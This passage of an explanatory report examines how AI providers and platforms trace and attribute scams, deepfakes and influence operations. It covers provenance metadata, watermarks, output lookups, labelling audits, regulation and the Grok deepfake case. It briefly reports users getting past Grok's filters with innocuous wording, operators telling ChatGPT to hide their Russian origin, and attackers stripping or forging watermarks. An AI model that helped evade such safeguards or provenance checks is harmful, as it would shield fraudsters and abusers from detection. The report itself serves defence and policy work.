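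If the Commission is right, the cause could be a weak method or unwillingness to use it. Two Reuters journalists won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on Meta's "willingness to expose users, including children, to scams", according to the prize citation (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). A platform can have a good signal and decide not to act on it, perhaps because the advertiser is paying.

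Meta's claim is therefore most believable for operations that must run many accounts cheaply, and much less believable for a few patient operators with separate devices. Meta expects AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, to put more pressure on its defences, although it has not yet seen scammers or influence operators use them at scale.

### Where the platform loses sight

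WhatsApp can see when Martin Hale sends messages, but encryption hides their content. If he persuades the retired teacher to switch to another company's app, WhatsApp can no longer see the timing either. The Ghanaian and Nigerian network deliberately moved people to websites and private channels that Meta couldn't see.

Behavioural detection is also of little use when there is no network. Suppose a man uses his nine-year-old account to send a former colleague one threatening message with a fake nude picture of her. He acts alone, without scripted posting or a suspicious device. Unless the platform can recognise the picture or the message, it depends on her to report him. The company whose model made the picture may have a clearer record of what he was trying to do.

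Intent is difficult to judge even when the platform can see everything an account has posted. Most of what the Ghanaian and Nigerian accounts did on Facebook and Instagram was preparation, which could be connected to fraud only through email addresses from outside the platform. A new Page with AI-generated pictures of injured dogs might belong to a scammer or to a real shelter with no photographer. The platform can check whether the same dogs appear on many other accounts, but it can't see whether the person who wrote the appeal asked a chatbot to invent the shelter.

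The table below compares what the model provider and the distribution platform can normally see when they are separate companies and the user reaches the model through an account with the provider. "Both" includes public information and cases where each company holds part of the record.

| Signal | Visible to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, refusals and rejected drafts | Provider only | Users may delete them or use another model |
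| Several supposed authors' texts coming from one request | Provider only | The platform may infer a link from matching posts |
| Plans and internal reports pasted in for editing | Provider only | Operators may exaggerate |
| Devices shared by social media accounts | Platform only | Families and agencies share devices too |
| Bursts of registrations by accounts that then lie dormant | Platform only | Many unused accounts are innocent |
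| Audience chosen and payment used for an advertisement | Platform only | Outsiders may still see the advertisement |
| Recipients' reports | Platform only | Many victims never report, and some reports are malicious |
| List of people who saw or answered a post | Platform only | Public replies are visible to everyone |
| Public posts and the times they appeared | Both | The platform may remove them before anyone else looks |
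| Public view and follower counts | Both | Neither measures persuasion |
| A user's IP address and device | Both | Each company sees only connections to its own service |
| Victims' private messages | Both | The provider needs the scammer to paste them in; on encrypted services, the platform needs a report |

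## Tracing a published item back to the model that made it

When the retired teacher complains about Ostrey Capital, the social network has the portrait of Martin Hale but not the prompt that produced it. A model provider may have the prompt, but nothing visible in the portrait shows which provider. Asking every provider about every suspicious picture would be slow and would expose many innocent people's posts, so the network needs a way to trace a picture to the model that made it.

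The provider can prepare for tracing by attaching a signed statement of origin to a picture's file or by hiding a watermark in the picture. Both are *provenance marks*, information about a file's origin that travels with the file. Without a mark, the provider can still do an *output lookup*, which is a search of its own records to see whether its model produced the picture.

A successful trace shows the network which company to ask about an item, but it isn't evidence of misuse. Google's watermarking system had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames when Gowal, Bunel and colleagues described it in *SynthID-Image* (2025), and most of those were presumably harmless. A trace also doesn't identify who posted the picture, since a journalist may copy Martin Hale's portrait into an article warning about the scam.

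Platforms can also use classifiers that estimate whether a picture is AI-generated. These work without the provider's help, but they usually can't tell which model made the picture, and determined attackers can often fool them. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) cite research in which attacks reduced some classifiers' detection rates for deepfakes to below 70 percent, and sometimes below 30 percent. They see classifiers as a last resort for files without a usable mark, and as the main defence against people who misuse open-weight models.

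### Signed metadata

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its specification, *Content Credentials*, covers photographs and edited files as well as AI output.

When a model returns the portrait of Martin Hale, the provider's software writes a set of statements about it, such as when it was made and that a generative model made it. One statement contains a hash of the picture, which ties the others to that file. The software bundles the statements, signs the bundle with a secret key, and embeds the signed package, which C2PA calls a manifest, in the image file.

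The social network can check the manifest without contacting the provider. As Young and colleagues describe the process, the network first looks for a manifest in the file. It then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers. Finally, it recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the network knows who signed the file and that nobody has altered the statements or the picture since.

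The check cannot show that the statements were true when the provider signed them. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, also points out that the hash leaves out part of the file, called an "exclusion range", which someone could alter without causing the check to fail. It argues that a sound system would detect a change to any part of the file, including other metadata.

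In practice, the manifest usually gets lost before anyone can tamper with it. It is stored in the file alongside the picture data, so a screenshot, which is a new file, doesn't contain it. Saving the picture again in another format or at another quality (re-encoding) often removes it too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that most ways of uploading a file strip the manifest. Editing software that supports C2PA can keep the old manifest and add a record of the new edit, but other software may discard the manifest or leave it with a hash that no longer matches.

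A missing manifest therefore doesn't show whether a model made an image. Martin Hale's portrait might lack one because the fraudster took a screenshot, because the model never added one, or because he is a real man photographed with a camera that doesn't support the standard.

A valid manifest can mislead people too. Young and colleagues describe someone using an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool accurately records that it altered the picture, but if a platform reduces this record to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss a real event as fake. They recommend showing which part of the picture was edited and, where possible, a small version of the original.

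### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, uses an encoder to write the watermark and a decoder to read it. After the model has made a picture, the encoder changes the pixels slightly in a pattern that people can't normally see. The decoder scores how likely a picture is to contain the pattern, and can also recover a short hidden message called the payload. SynthID-O, the version available to Google's partners, holds a payload of 136 bits in a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

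The social network can run the decoder itself if the provider shares it, or send the picture to the provider's checking service. Providers have a reason to limit access to the decoder, because unlimited use helps attackers learn how to defeat the watermark, but many companies need to use the system. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before anyone opens a decoder to the public.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday change, including cropping, compression, colour filters and added text. They set the decoder to flag one unmarked picture in a thousand by mistake, on average, under the most severe changes. It detected the watermark in 99.98 percent of marked pictures when the strength of each change was random, and in 99.72 percent when every change was at its most severe. The best competing system tested detected its watermark in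 90.62 and 83.37 percent, respectively.

These results are impressive, but Google DeepMind was testing its own product, and the changes were not deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove even the most robust watermarks. Attackers might also forge a watermark, which would send an investigator to the wrong company.

The test setting would also produce too many false alarms for a large platform. If one in a thousand unmarked pictures triggers a false alarm, a platform that checks 10 million unmarked pictures a day gets 10,000 false alarms. The platform can require a higher score, but it will then miss more marked pictures. Gowal and colleagues also recommend letting the decoder return no verdict when the score is ambiguous.

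Finding a SynthID watermark no longer shows that Google's own model made the picture. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) detected SynthID in files from OpenAI and Runway, a video-generation company, as well as from Google's Gemini. When several companies share one watermarking system, the watermark's payload has to show which of them made the picture.

A watermark can also help recover a manifest that a file has lost. The provider keeps a copy of the manifest in a database and puts a reference number in the watermark. Someone who reads the number can then look up the manifest.

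Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results a checker might get from the manifest, the watermark and a perceptual hash. Twenty gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the manifest was still in the file and its hash matched. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. The combinations are not equally common, so this doesn't mean a third of checks succeed.

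All 20 require an exact copy of the file that the provider signed. If a social network re-encodes the portrait, the hash will no longer match, even if the watermark is intact. The network is therefore most likely to get a conclusive result if it checks each file before processing it. Checking the published version can give only a weaker result. Young and colleagues would withhold such results from the public, who might trust them too much, but make them available to forensic investigators. Sharing them with fraud teams also seems right, because those teams can weigh a probable watermark against payment records and shared devices.

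### Output lookup

For an output lookup, the provider stores each output, or a hash of it, with the requesting account and the time. The platform sends the suspicious item or its hash, and the provider searches for a match.

To find an altered picture, the provider needs a perceptual hash or an embedding, a list of numbers representing what the picture looks like. For text, it can search for the words, as OpenAI did when it matched the "Fish Food" tweets to the prompt that produced them. A lookup needs no mark in the published item and can lead directly to an account. But it reveals to the provider what the platform is investigating, unless the companies use cryptography to hide the query.

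A lookup fails if the provider has deleted the record or if no provider kept one, as with zero data retention and locally run models. Heavy changes to the item can also hide a match.

Rare errors add up when a platform makes many queries. Suppose platforms send a provider 10 million queries a day, nearly all about items its model did not make, and the search wrongly reports a match once in a million queries:

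10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 wrong matches a day

Ten false matches a day is about 3,650 a year. How much they matter depends on the number of correct matches. If the search also finds 100,000 real outputs a day, the errors are a tiny fraction of the results, but if it finds only 40, one match in five points to an innocent account. Ten pictures a day are few enough for someone to compare by eye, and Young and colleagues recommend human review of perceptual-hash matches.

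The error rate also rises with the number of pictures the provider stores. Suppose the provider stores a billion pictures, and two unrelated pictures match by accident once in a million billion comparisons. Each query involves a billion comparisons, so the chance of an accidental match is about one in a million. With ten billion stored pictures, the chance rises to about one in 100,000, and the ten wrong matches a day become 100.

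Gowal and colleagues conclude that a provider needs retention rules, such as keeping embeddings only for a fixed period. Deleting old records improves accuracy as well as privacy, but it makes older frauds impossible to trace. They also suggest requiring both a watermark and a match in the stored records, which would make forgery harder.

### Why short texts are harder to trace

Suppose the social network wants to trace Martin Hale's 20-word opening message instead of his portrait. Signed metadata won't help, because C2PA metadata for text works only in formats that have a place to store it, such as PDF and Office files, and a message pasted into a chat has none.

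A text watermark has to work through word choice. In one common design, the model uses a secret key to divide its possible next words into two halves at each step, and favours one half. Anyone with the key can calculate what share of a text's words came from the favoured halves. That share should be about half in ordinary text and higher in watermarked text.

If a detector raises an alarm when at least 75 percent of the words come from the favoured half, an ordinary 20-word message has about a 2 percent chance of triggering it, because 15 or more of its words will fall in that half by chance. At 10 million messages a day, that would cause roughly 200,000 false alarms daily. An ordinary 200-word text would need 150 such words, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion. Real systems are more refined, but they all need enough words to distinguish a pattern from chance.

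Pictures have far more room for a watermark than short texts do. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values in which to hide a 136-bit payload, while a 20-word message contains 20 word choices. Some of those choices are very limited, because few words can follow "thank you very", and a watermark can't favour one word over another where only one would make sense.

Paraphrasing makes a text harder to trace because it replaces the words that carry evidence of its origin. Young and colleagues say that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing, whether by hand or with a tool, and perform worse on short texts.

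Output lookup also has trouble with short texts. An exact search fails if the fraudster changes a few words. A looser search can find edited copies, but it also returns similar messages that people wrote independently. Thousands of honest users may have asked a model for something like "Would you like to hear more about our new fund?" Even an exact match may mislead if the text was in the user's prompt, because the user may have written it and asked the model only to check the spelling.

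A provider can trace a short message more reliably by searching for something distinctive near the text, such as a web address. It can also search for a batch of messages that one account requested together, because several matches at once are unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Marks that identify an account

A mark can identify only the model that made a picture, or also the account that requested it. The technical difference is small, because 30 bits are enough to give a billion accounts different numbers, and a 136-bit payload has ample space for that.

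However, reading an account number correctly is harder than detecting a watermark. Under the most severe combinations of changes in Gowal and colleagues' tests, the decoder still detected 98 percent of the watermarks but read only about 89 percent of the payload's bits correctly, an average of 14 errors in 136 bits. To reduce misreadings, a designer can repeat the number or add error correction, which the tests did not use. This precaution matters more for accounts than for models, because a misread account number could lead a provider to accuse the wrong customer.

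A mark containing an account number would also reduce privacy much more than one that identifies only the model. Millions of people share the mark of a popular model, so it reveals little about any one of them. An account number would be the same on everything a person makes. Anyone able to read it could connect a woman's anonymous cartoon of a government minister to her daughter's birthday invitation, which has her address on it. The mark would expose her more than it would the fraudster, who registered with a false name and a stolen card.

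One compromise is for the provider to give every picture its own random reference number and privately keep the list that links numbers to accounts. Outsiders then couldn't tell from the numbers that two pictures came from the same person, but the provider could still find the account during an investigation, until it deleted the list. A hacker might still steal the provider's records, or a government might demand them. But those records already contain the user's prompts, so the list adds less risk than a permanent account number in every published file.

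The signature on a C2PA manifest identifies the signer, which is normally a company when the item is a chatbot's picture. If individuals sign their own work, the certificate may identify them. Microsoft has described ways to protect signers' identities, from pseudonyms to stronger forms of anonymity, while keeping the signature verifiable.

California has written part of this distinction into law. Large providers must offer the public a free detection tool that shows "system provenance data", which the California State Assembly defines as data that can't reasonably be linked to a particular user. *California § 22757.2*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, prohibits the tool from showing any personal provenance data it finds. A platform can therefore use the tool to learn which provider's model made Martin Hale's portrait, but it must ask the provider about the account.

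### Whether platforms keep and display the marks

A provider's mark is useful to a platform only if the platform looks for it. Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for signatures attached by AI services, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Auditors have tested such claims by uploading AI-generated files and checking which ones get labeled.

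In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported on 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

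In March 2026, a second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, covered more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Providers were partly at fault, since Meta's AI website did not seem to add C2PA metadata. Labelling could work well when providers and platforms both did their part. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a summary of the audit by IPTC, a news-industry standards body.

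In the newest study, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms on 21 September 2026. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable marks. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

Instagram's apparent rise from 14 to 82 percent in six months is encouraging, but the two audits used different tools, and 17 files is a very small sample. Results for individual providers also varied. YouTube missed the OpenAI video in September, though it had caught all the OpenAI content tested in March.

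Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts to see which marks had survived. The platforms had removed most of the original marks, and only TikTok consistently added its own to the files. The original marks that survived were the signals that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect, which fits the expectation that watermarks outlast metadata. If someone downloads Martin Hale's portrait from one network and posts it on another, the second network may therefore find a watermark but no manifest.

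These audits count visible labels, but an investigator needs to know which model made the item. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Such a platform would fail the audit even though it knows which company to ask about a scam. Conversely, a label that a user added voluntarily informs viewers but does not identify the model.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 existing posts, found by searching for terms such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of the deepfakes, or 33 percent, had a platform label. The researchers counted only content with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. The lower rate suggests that real-world deepfakes often reach platforms without usable marks, though the auditors' simple test pictures are not directly comparable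 with material people post to deceive.

Platforms that can't read a mark themselves could use the providers' public detectors, but these are not yet dependable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports on 243 tests that the publication ran with WITNESS, a human rights organisation, after new laws took effect in August 2026. Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised all the images made by its own AI.

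### Who must write the marks and who must read them

The European Union, California and China all require providers to mark AI-generated content. They differ more over what platforms must do with the marks. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Duty to write marks | Duty to read marks | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers mark images, audio, video and text | None in Article 50; separate EU law encourages the largest platforms to label deepfakes | New systems since 2 August 2026; older systems since 2 December 2026 |
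| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Providers with over one million monthly users mark images, audio and video | Large platforms detect and display standard provenance data | Providers since 2 August 2026; platforms from 1 January 2027 |
| China, labelling measures of 2025 | Providers add visible labels and marks in file metadata | Platforms check the metadata and label posts | Since 1 September 2025 |

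The later European date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the amendment gave providers extra time for systems already on the market before 2 August. That time ran out on 2 December. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever is higher.

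Article 50 requires a machine-readable mark that makes the output detectable as AI-generated. That helps a platform label the portrait, but a mark that only identifies it as AI-generated would not show which provider to ask. On 10 June 2026, the Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice that sets out practical steps for meeting the requirement. Indicator counted 82 companies that had signed the relevant section and so agreed to build a detector.

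Article 50 also requires anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes to disclose this visibly, but it exempts purely personal, non-professional use. Platforms instead come under the Digital Services Act, which requires services with more than 45 million monthly EU users to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. Rijsbosch and colleagues call such labelling a clear expectation rather than a direct legal obligation.

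California's rules are more useful for tracing. The hidden mark must include the provider's name, the version of the AI system and the creation date, which is close to what a platform needs for an enquiry. From January, social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards. They must also show it to users and, as far as technically feasible, keep it in the file. The duty to keep the data would end much of the stripping that the audits found.

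Because the rule focuses on standards, a platform may not have to look for a company's private watermark, which is often the only mark left. Young and colleagues also warn that the rule could make platforms display older kinds of metadata that anyone can edit. They consider another part of the law unrealistic. It requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible, and no current mark meets that description against a skilled attacker.

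Also from January, California will bar websites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering ones that don't add such marks. This rule covers open-weight models, which most provider duties don't cover, but it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

China's rules give platforms the most active role. Under the 2025 measures, a platform that finds a provider's mark in a post's metadata must label the post as AI-generated. If only the user declares that it is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If the platform detects other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being generated. These three labels let platforms act on weak evidence without presenting it as certain. China's earlier rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated and AI-altered media, also require providers to store logs and forbid anyone to delete or conceal the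 labels. The logs could support an output lookup, but they also increase what the state can demand to see.

The European and California rules do little to help platforms trace the text of a scam. California's law does not cover text, according to the National Law Review. European guidance exempts short outputs and AI-generated translations from the marking duty, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*. Martin Hale's portrait must carry a mark if these laws cover the provider it came from, but his 20-word opening message and its Spanish translation don't have to. A platform that wants to trace those messages still depends on the provider's logs.

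## Combining the evidence and naming the actor

The model provider may already suspect the man who asked for Martin Hale's portrait, and the social network may suspect the advertiser who used it. Either suspicion alone is probably too weak to justify a ban, but the two together can be much stronger.

Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and the provider's test flags 95 percent of fraudsters and 0.5 percent of innocent people. Among a million accounts, the test flags 95 of the 100 fraudsters and about 5,000 innocent people. A flagged account therefore has about a 1.9 percent chance of belonging to a fraudster.

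The social network has its own signal, which is many new accounts registering from one IP address. Suppose this applies to 80 percent of fraudsters and 0.8 percent of innocent people, so it is 100 times more likely for a fraudster. Used alone, this signal performs even worse than the provider's test, because it flags 80 fraudsters and about 8,000 innocent people.

The companies now look only at people both have flagged. If the signals are independent within each group, an innocent person with one signal is no more likely than any other innocent person to have the other, and the same is true among fraudsters. The network will then have flagged 76 of the 95 fraudsters the provider flagged, but only 40 of the 5,000 innocent people it flagged. The chance that an account flagged by both belongs to a fraudster is 76 in 116, or about 66 percent.

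The same result comes from multiplying the odds. They start at 1 to 9,999, the provider's test multiplies them by 190 (95 divided by 0.5), and the network's signal multiplies them by 100:

1/9,999 × 190 × 100 ≈ 1.9

Odds of 1.9 to 1 are a probability of about 66 percent, which is still too low for an automatic ban, since 40 innocent people would lose their accounts. But an investigator can read 116 files far more easily than 5,095. However, 24 of the 100 fraudsters escape because at least one of the companies did not flag them.

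This works only if the companies have matched the right people. If they match accounts by a university's IP address, they may combine a fraudster's prompts with a student's advertisements. Cryptographic matching can keep the two lists private, but it doesn't prevent false matches caused by a poorly chosen identifier.

### When both signals have the same cause

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a person's internet traffic through another computer, which hides their IP address. VPN users often share an address with strangers, so they could easily trigger the network's signal. If the provider's test also counts a hidden location as suspicious, both companies may be flagging people for using a VPN.

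The table shows how this affects the result. Only the overlap among innocent people changes. The provider's test still flags 95 fraudsters and 5,000 innocent people, and the network's signal still applies to 76 of those fraudsters.

| Share of the 5,000 innocent people who also have the network's signal | Innocent people flagged by both | Chance that an account flagged by both belongs to a fraudster |
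|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (independent signals) | 40 | 66% |
| 8% | 400 | 16% |
| 40% | 2,000 | 3.7% |

In the bottom row, the network's signal can still be 100 times as likely for fraudsters as for other users across all accounts. But among accounts the provider has already flagged, it is only twice as likely for fraudsters, so it adds very little evidence.

Companies that exchange only risk scores cannot detect this problem. They also need to tell each other roughly what each score is based on. OpenAI, for example, does not allow access from Russia, so a student in Moscow who wants to use ChatGPT has to hide their location just as a propagandist does.

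A company can also mistake its own tip for new evidence. If the social network reports the fraudster to the provider and the provider bans him based on that report alone, the network learns nothing new from the ban. Meta investigated the International Burke Institute because of information from OpenAI, so its decision to investigate did not independently confirm that information. The advertising payments that Meta then found were new evidence, because OpenAI had no access to them.

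### Four levels of attribution

Even when both companies are sure that Ostrey Capital is a fraud, the question "who is behind it?" can mean whether two accounts have the same holder, whether several holders form one network, which organisation employs them, or whether a government sponsors the work.

| Level | What the model provider can offer | What the platform can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Same account holder | Email address, payment card, device | The same details from its own service |
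| Same network | One prompt that supplied text to many profiles | Shared devices, simultaneous posting, profiles that promote each other |
| Same organisation | Work reports, staff lists, contracts | Advertising payments, locations of Page administrators |
| State sponsor | Documents that mention a government client or superior | Choice of targets and timing, which are rarely conclusive |

An exact match between identifiers can settle the lowest level of attribution, which is whether two accounts have the same user. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that were drafting phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. At least one of the accounts was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. This is good evidence that the same user controlled both, though people steal and share email accounts.

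Identifying a network of accounts takes more inference. In the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, ChatGPT users generated criticism of American trade policy to post on X. Based on how the X accounts interacted, OpenAI judged that they belonged to a wider network, which was also trying to discredit OpenAI. Real supporters of a cause also interact with each other, so X's device records would be a useful check on that judgment.

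The same investigation covered the campaign against American data centres. In both cases, the group wrote its prompts in simplified Chinese, used VPNs and posed as Americans. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI thought both probably originated in China but traced only the data-centre campaign to a particular technology company. Language and VPN use were enough to suggest a country but not to identify the groups' employer.

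The company also held several contracts with regional Chinese governments. That makes official sponsorship more plausible, but a contractor can also have private clients or promote itself. Proving it would require something like an order or invoice for this campaign.

### Clues that mislead

The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT, in Russian, to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the mostly English posts that resulted. OpenAI could read the instruction, while the platforms received only the disguised text.

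The institute was less careful on its website, where one article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. OpenAI concluded that someone had probably machine-translated a Slavic text, but the error doesn't identify the specific language or the country.

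OpenAI's evidence pointing to Russia came from the ChatGPT accounts, but the company could not work out how the accounts' users were connected to the institute, or to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. The institute disputed *Le Monde*'s coverage of the findings in a statement that the Council on Foreign Relations called heated.

Working hours can be just as ambiguous. OpenAI banned a group of Korean-speaking users who were developing malware and whose activity fitted time zones eight and nine hours ahead of UTC. North and South Korea share a language and a time zone, so neither clue can distinguish them. The activity also overlapped with a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, which is a better reason to suspect the North. OpenAI called the evidence consistent with North Korean actors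 but did not itself attribute the activity to them. Posting times on a social network are even weaker evidence, because anyone can schedule a post.

The infrastructure used in an attack can point to a victim instead of the attacker. Attackers whom Anthropic associates with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, obtained a company's key to an AI service. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the account holder on record was the company they had robbed.

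The attacker's skill used to be another clue to their identity, because elaborate attacks needed a large, well-funded team. Anthropic no longer considers this clue reliable, since lone criminals using AI have run campaigns that until recently would have required many specialists.

### How OpenAI recognised "A2Z"

In early June 2024, OpenAI banned the A2Z accounts, which had been using its API to write social media comments. OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024) describes about 150 matching profiles on X and Facebook. Many praised Azerbaijan, which helped give the operation its name. Others promoted the United Arab Emirates to investors or took sides in European politics. This mix of causes suggested a business with several clients.

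The profiles stopped posting for many weeks after the ban. Some resumed in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated but had not come from OpenAI's models. The operators had probably switched to another model.

The following spring, Anthropic exposed a commercial service that used Claude to run 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when they should like or share real users' posts. Anthropic found at least four campaigns, including one that presented the United Arab Emirates as a good place to do business, but did not know who was behind them.

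This was the report that led OpenAI back to A2Z. OpenAI announced the connection in October 2025 and credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting".

The shared enthusiasm for the Emirates would not have been enough evidence on its own, because many public relations firms are paid to express it. Profile names or repeated wording would be much better evidence. Publishing such details lets any company check them against its own records without either side handing over users' private conversations.

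But the public link came 16 months after OpenAI's ban, and operators can read threat reports too. The link also connected two sets of activity without identifying the business or its clients. X and Facebook may have been better placed to notice the change of model, since they hosted profiles that had posted OpenAI's text before the ban and apparently another model's text after it.

### One actor, several names

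"A2Z" was OpenAI's own label, so searching for it in Anthropic's records would have found nothing. Cybersecurity companies also use different names for the same activity. The Chinese-language phishing accounts overlapped with activity that Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH and Volexity calls UTA0388. Proofpoint calls the malware involved HealthKick, and Volexity calls it GOVERSHELL. An analyst who knows only one company's names could easily miss the evidence the other has published.

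Separate names for the same actor also inflate the totals. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024. Adding Anthropic's cases to that figure counts the actor behind A2Z twice.

But companies have a good reason not to merge the names immediately. Each name stands for the evidence one company has collected, and two collections can overlap without describing the same people. Suppose OpenAI had filed all its phishing accounts under UTA0388 and a third of them turned out to belong to someone else. Every later report that relied on the name would contain the same mistake.

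Anthropic avoids this problem in naming a Russian espionage actor. It uses its own label, GTG-20006, and adds that its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a name other investigators will recognise. Readers can then find related research without assuming a perfect match. It would also help if companies routinely stated which evidence overlaps and how confident they are in the match.

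### When one owner holds both records

The labelling audits give some reason to doubt that missing information is the main obstacle. If it were, companies that own both a model and a platform should do much better than the rest, but Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. The scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more serious test.

xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, have been sister companies under one parent since March 2025. The fullest official account of the scandal is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. People can use Grok on its own website or inside X, and they can also tag the @Grok account in a public conversation, where it posts the resulting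 picture for everyone to see. Nobody needed a watermark or an output lookup to find out which model had made those pictures.

In late December 2025, xAI added a button for editing other people's pictures on X. Users soon used harmless-sounding words to get past Grok's filters and produce sexualised images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million. The Canadian regulator did not endorse a figure, but it concluded that the services contained such images, and the companies did not deny this.

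Both companies say they learned of the problem on 28 December and began searching for offending material that day. On 8 January, xAI blocked such requests to the @Grok account and restricted its image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to Grok's other versions on 14 January. X also suspended repeat offenders and reported some to the police. In March, X told the regulator that violations by Grok had fallen by about half, but the regulator could not tell what total had halved.

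xAI and X argued that the users who wrote the prompts were responsible for the images. The regulator rejected this in June 2026 because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found that both had broken the law by using personal information without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. It also judged their response, which came after a delay of more than ten days, "insufficient and untimely".

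xAI and X disputed the findings and declined to suspend the image tool while they proved that their safeguards worked. They did agree to independent audits. The regulator had no power to order anything more, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) acknowledges, and it left the case unresolved. That same week, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

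xAI did lack some information, but it was about its own product, and no other company's records could have supplied it. xAI told the regulator it had no reliable way to count the harmful images made on the standalone service. Its advance assessment had rated the occasional sexual deepfake a low risk and had not considered that large numbers of people might make them.

Missing information also cannot explain the delay after 28 December. The companies took 11 days to restrict image generation to subscribers, although they did not need to be able to recognise an abusive picture to do so. They could have switched the feature off while they improved the filters. The most reasonable conclusion is that they were unwilling to give up the feature, at least for those 11 days.

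The companies' motive is less certain. They say they never intended Grok to make such images. Understaffing may have played a part, since internal documents reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites that figure and adds that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok. Paris prosecutors told American authorities that the controversy may have been "deliberately orchestrated" to raise the companies' value (Fortune, 2026). The prosecutors have since opened a criminal investigation, according to Davies (2026) in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, but no court has ruled on whether the controversy was orchestrated.

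Other regulators have yet to reach a decision. The European Commission opened its case in January, and Vergnolle still described it as pending in early December. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is investigating only X. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, and it has made no findings on whether X broke them, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). British online safety law applies mainly to search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service, even though the same parent company owned both services.

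## Sharing fingerprints of known content: the counter-terrorism database

Most companies that hold parts of the same case have no common owner, so they have to agree on what to send each other. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. It is now an independent non-profit and had 39 members at the end of 2025. Its main technical tool is a database of hashes that lets a member recognise a file another member has already found, without receiving the file or learning who posted it.

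### From one company's find to another's match

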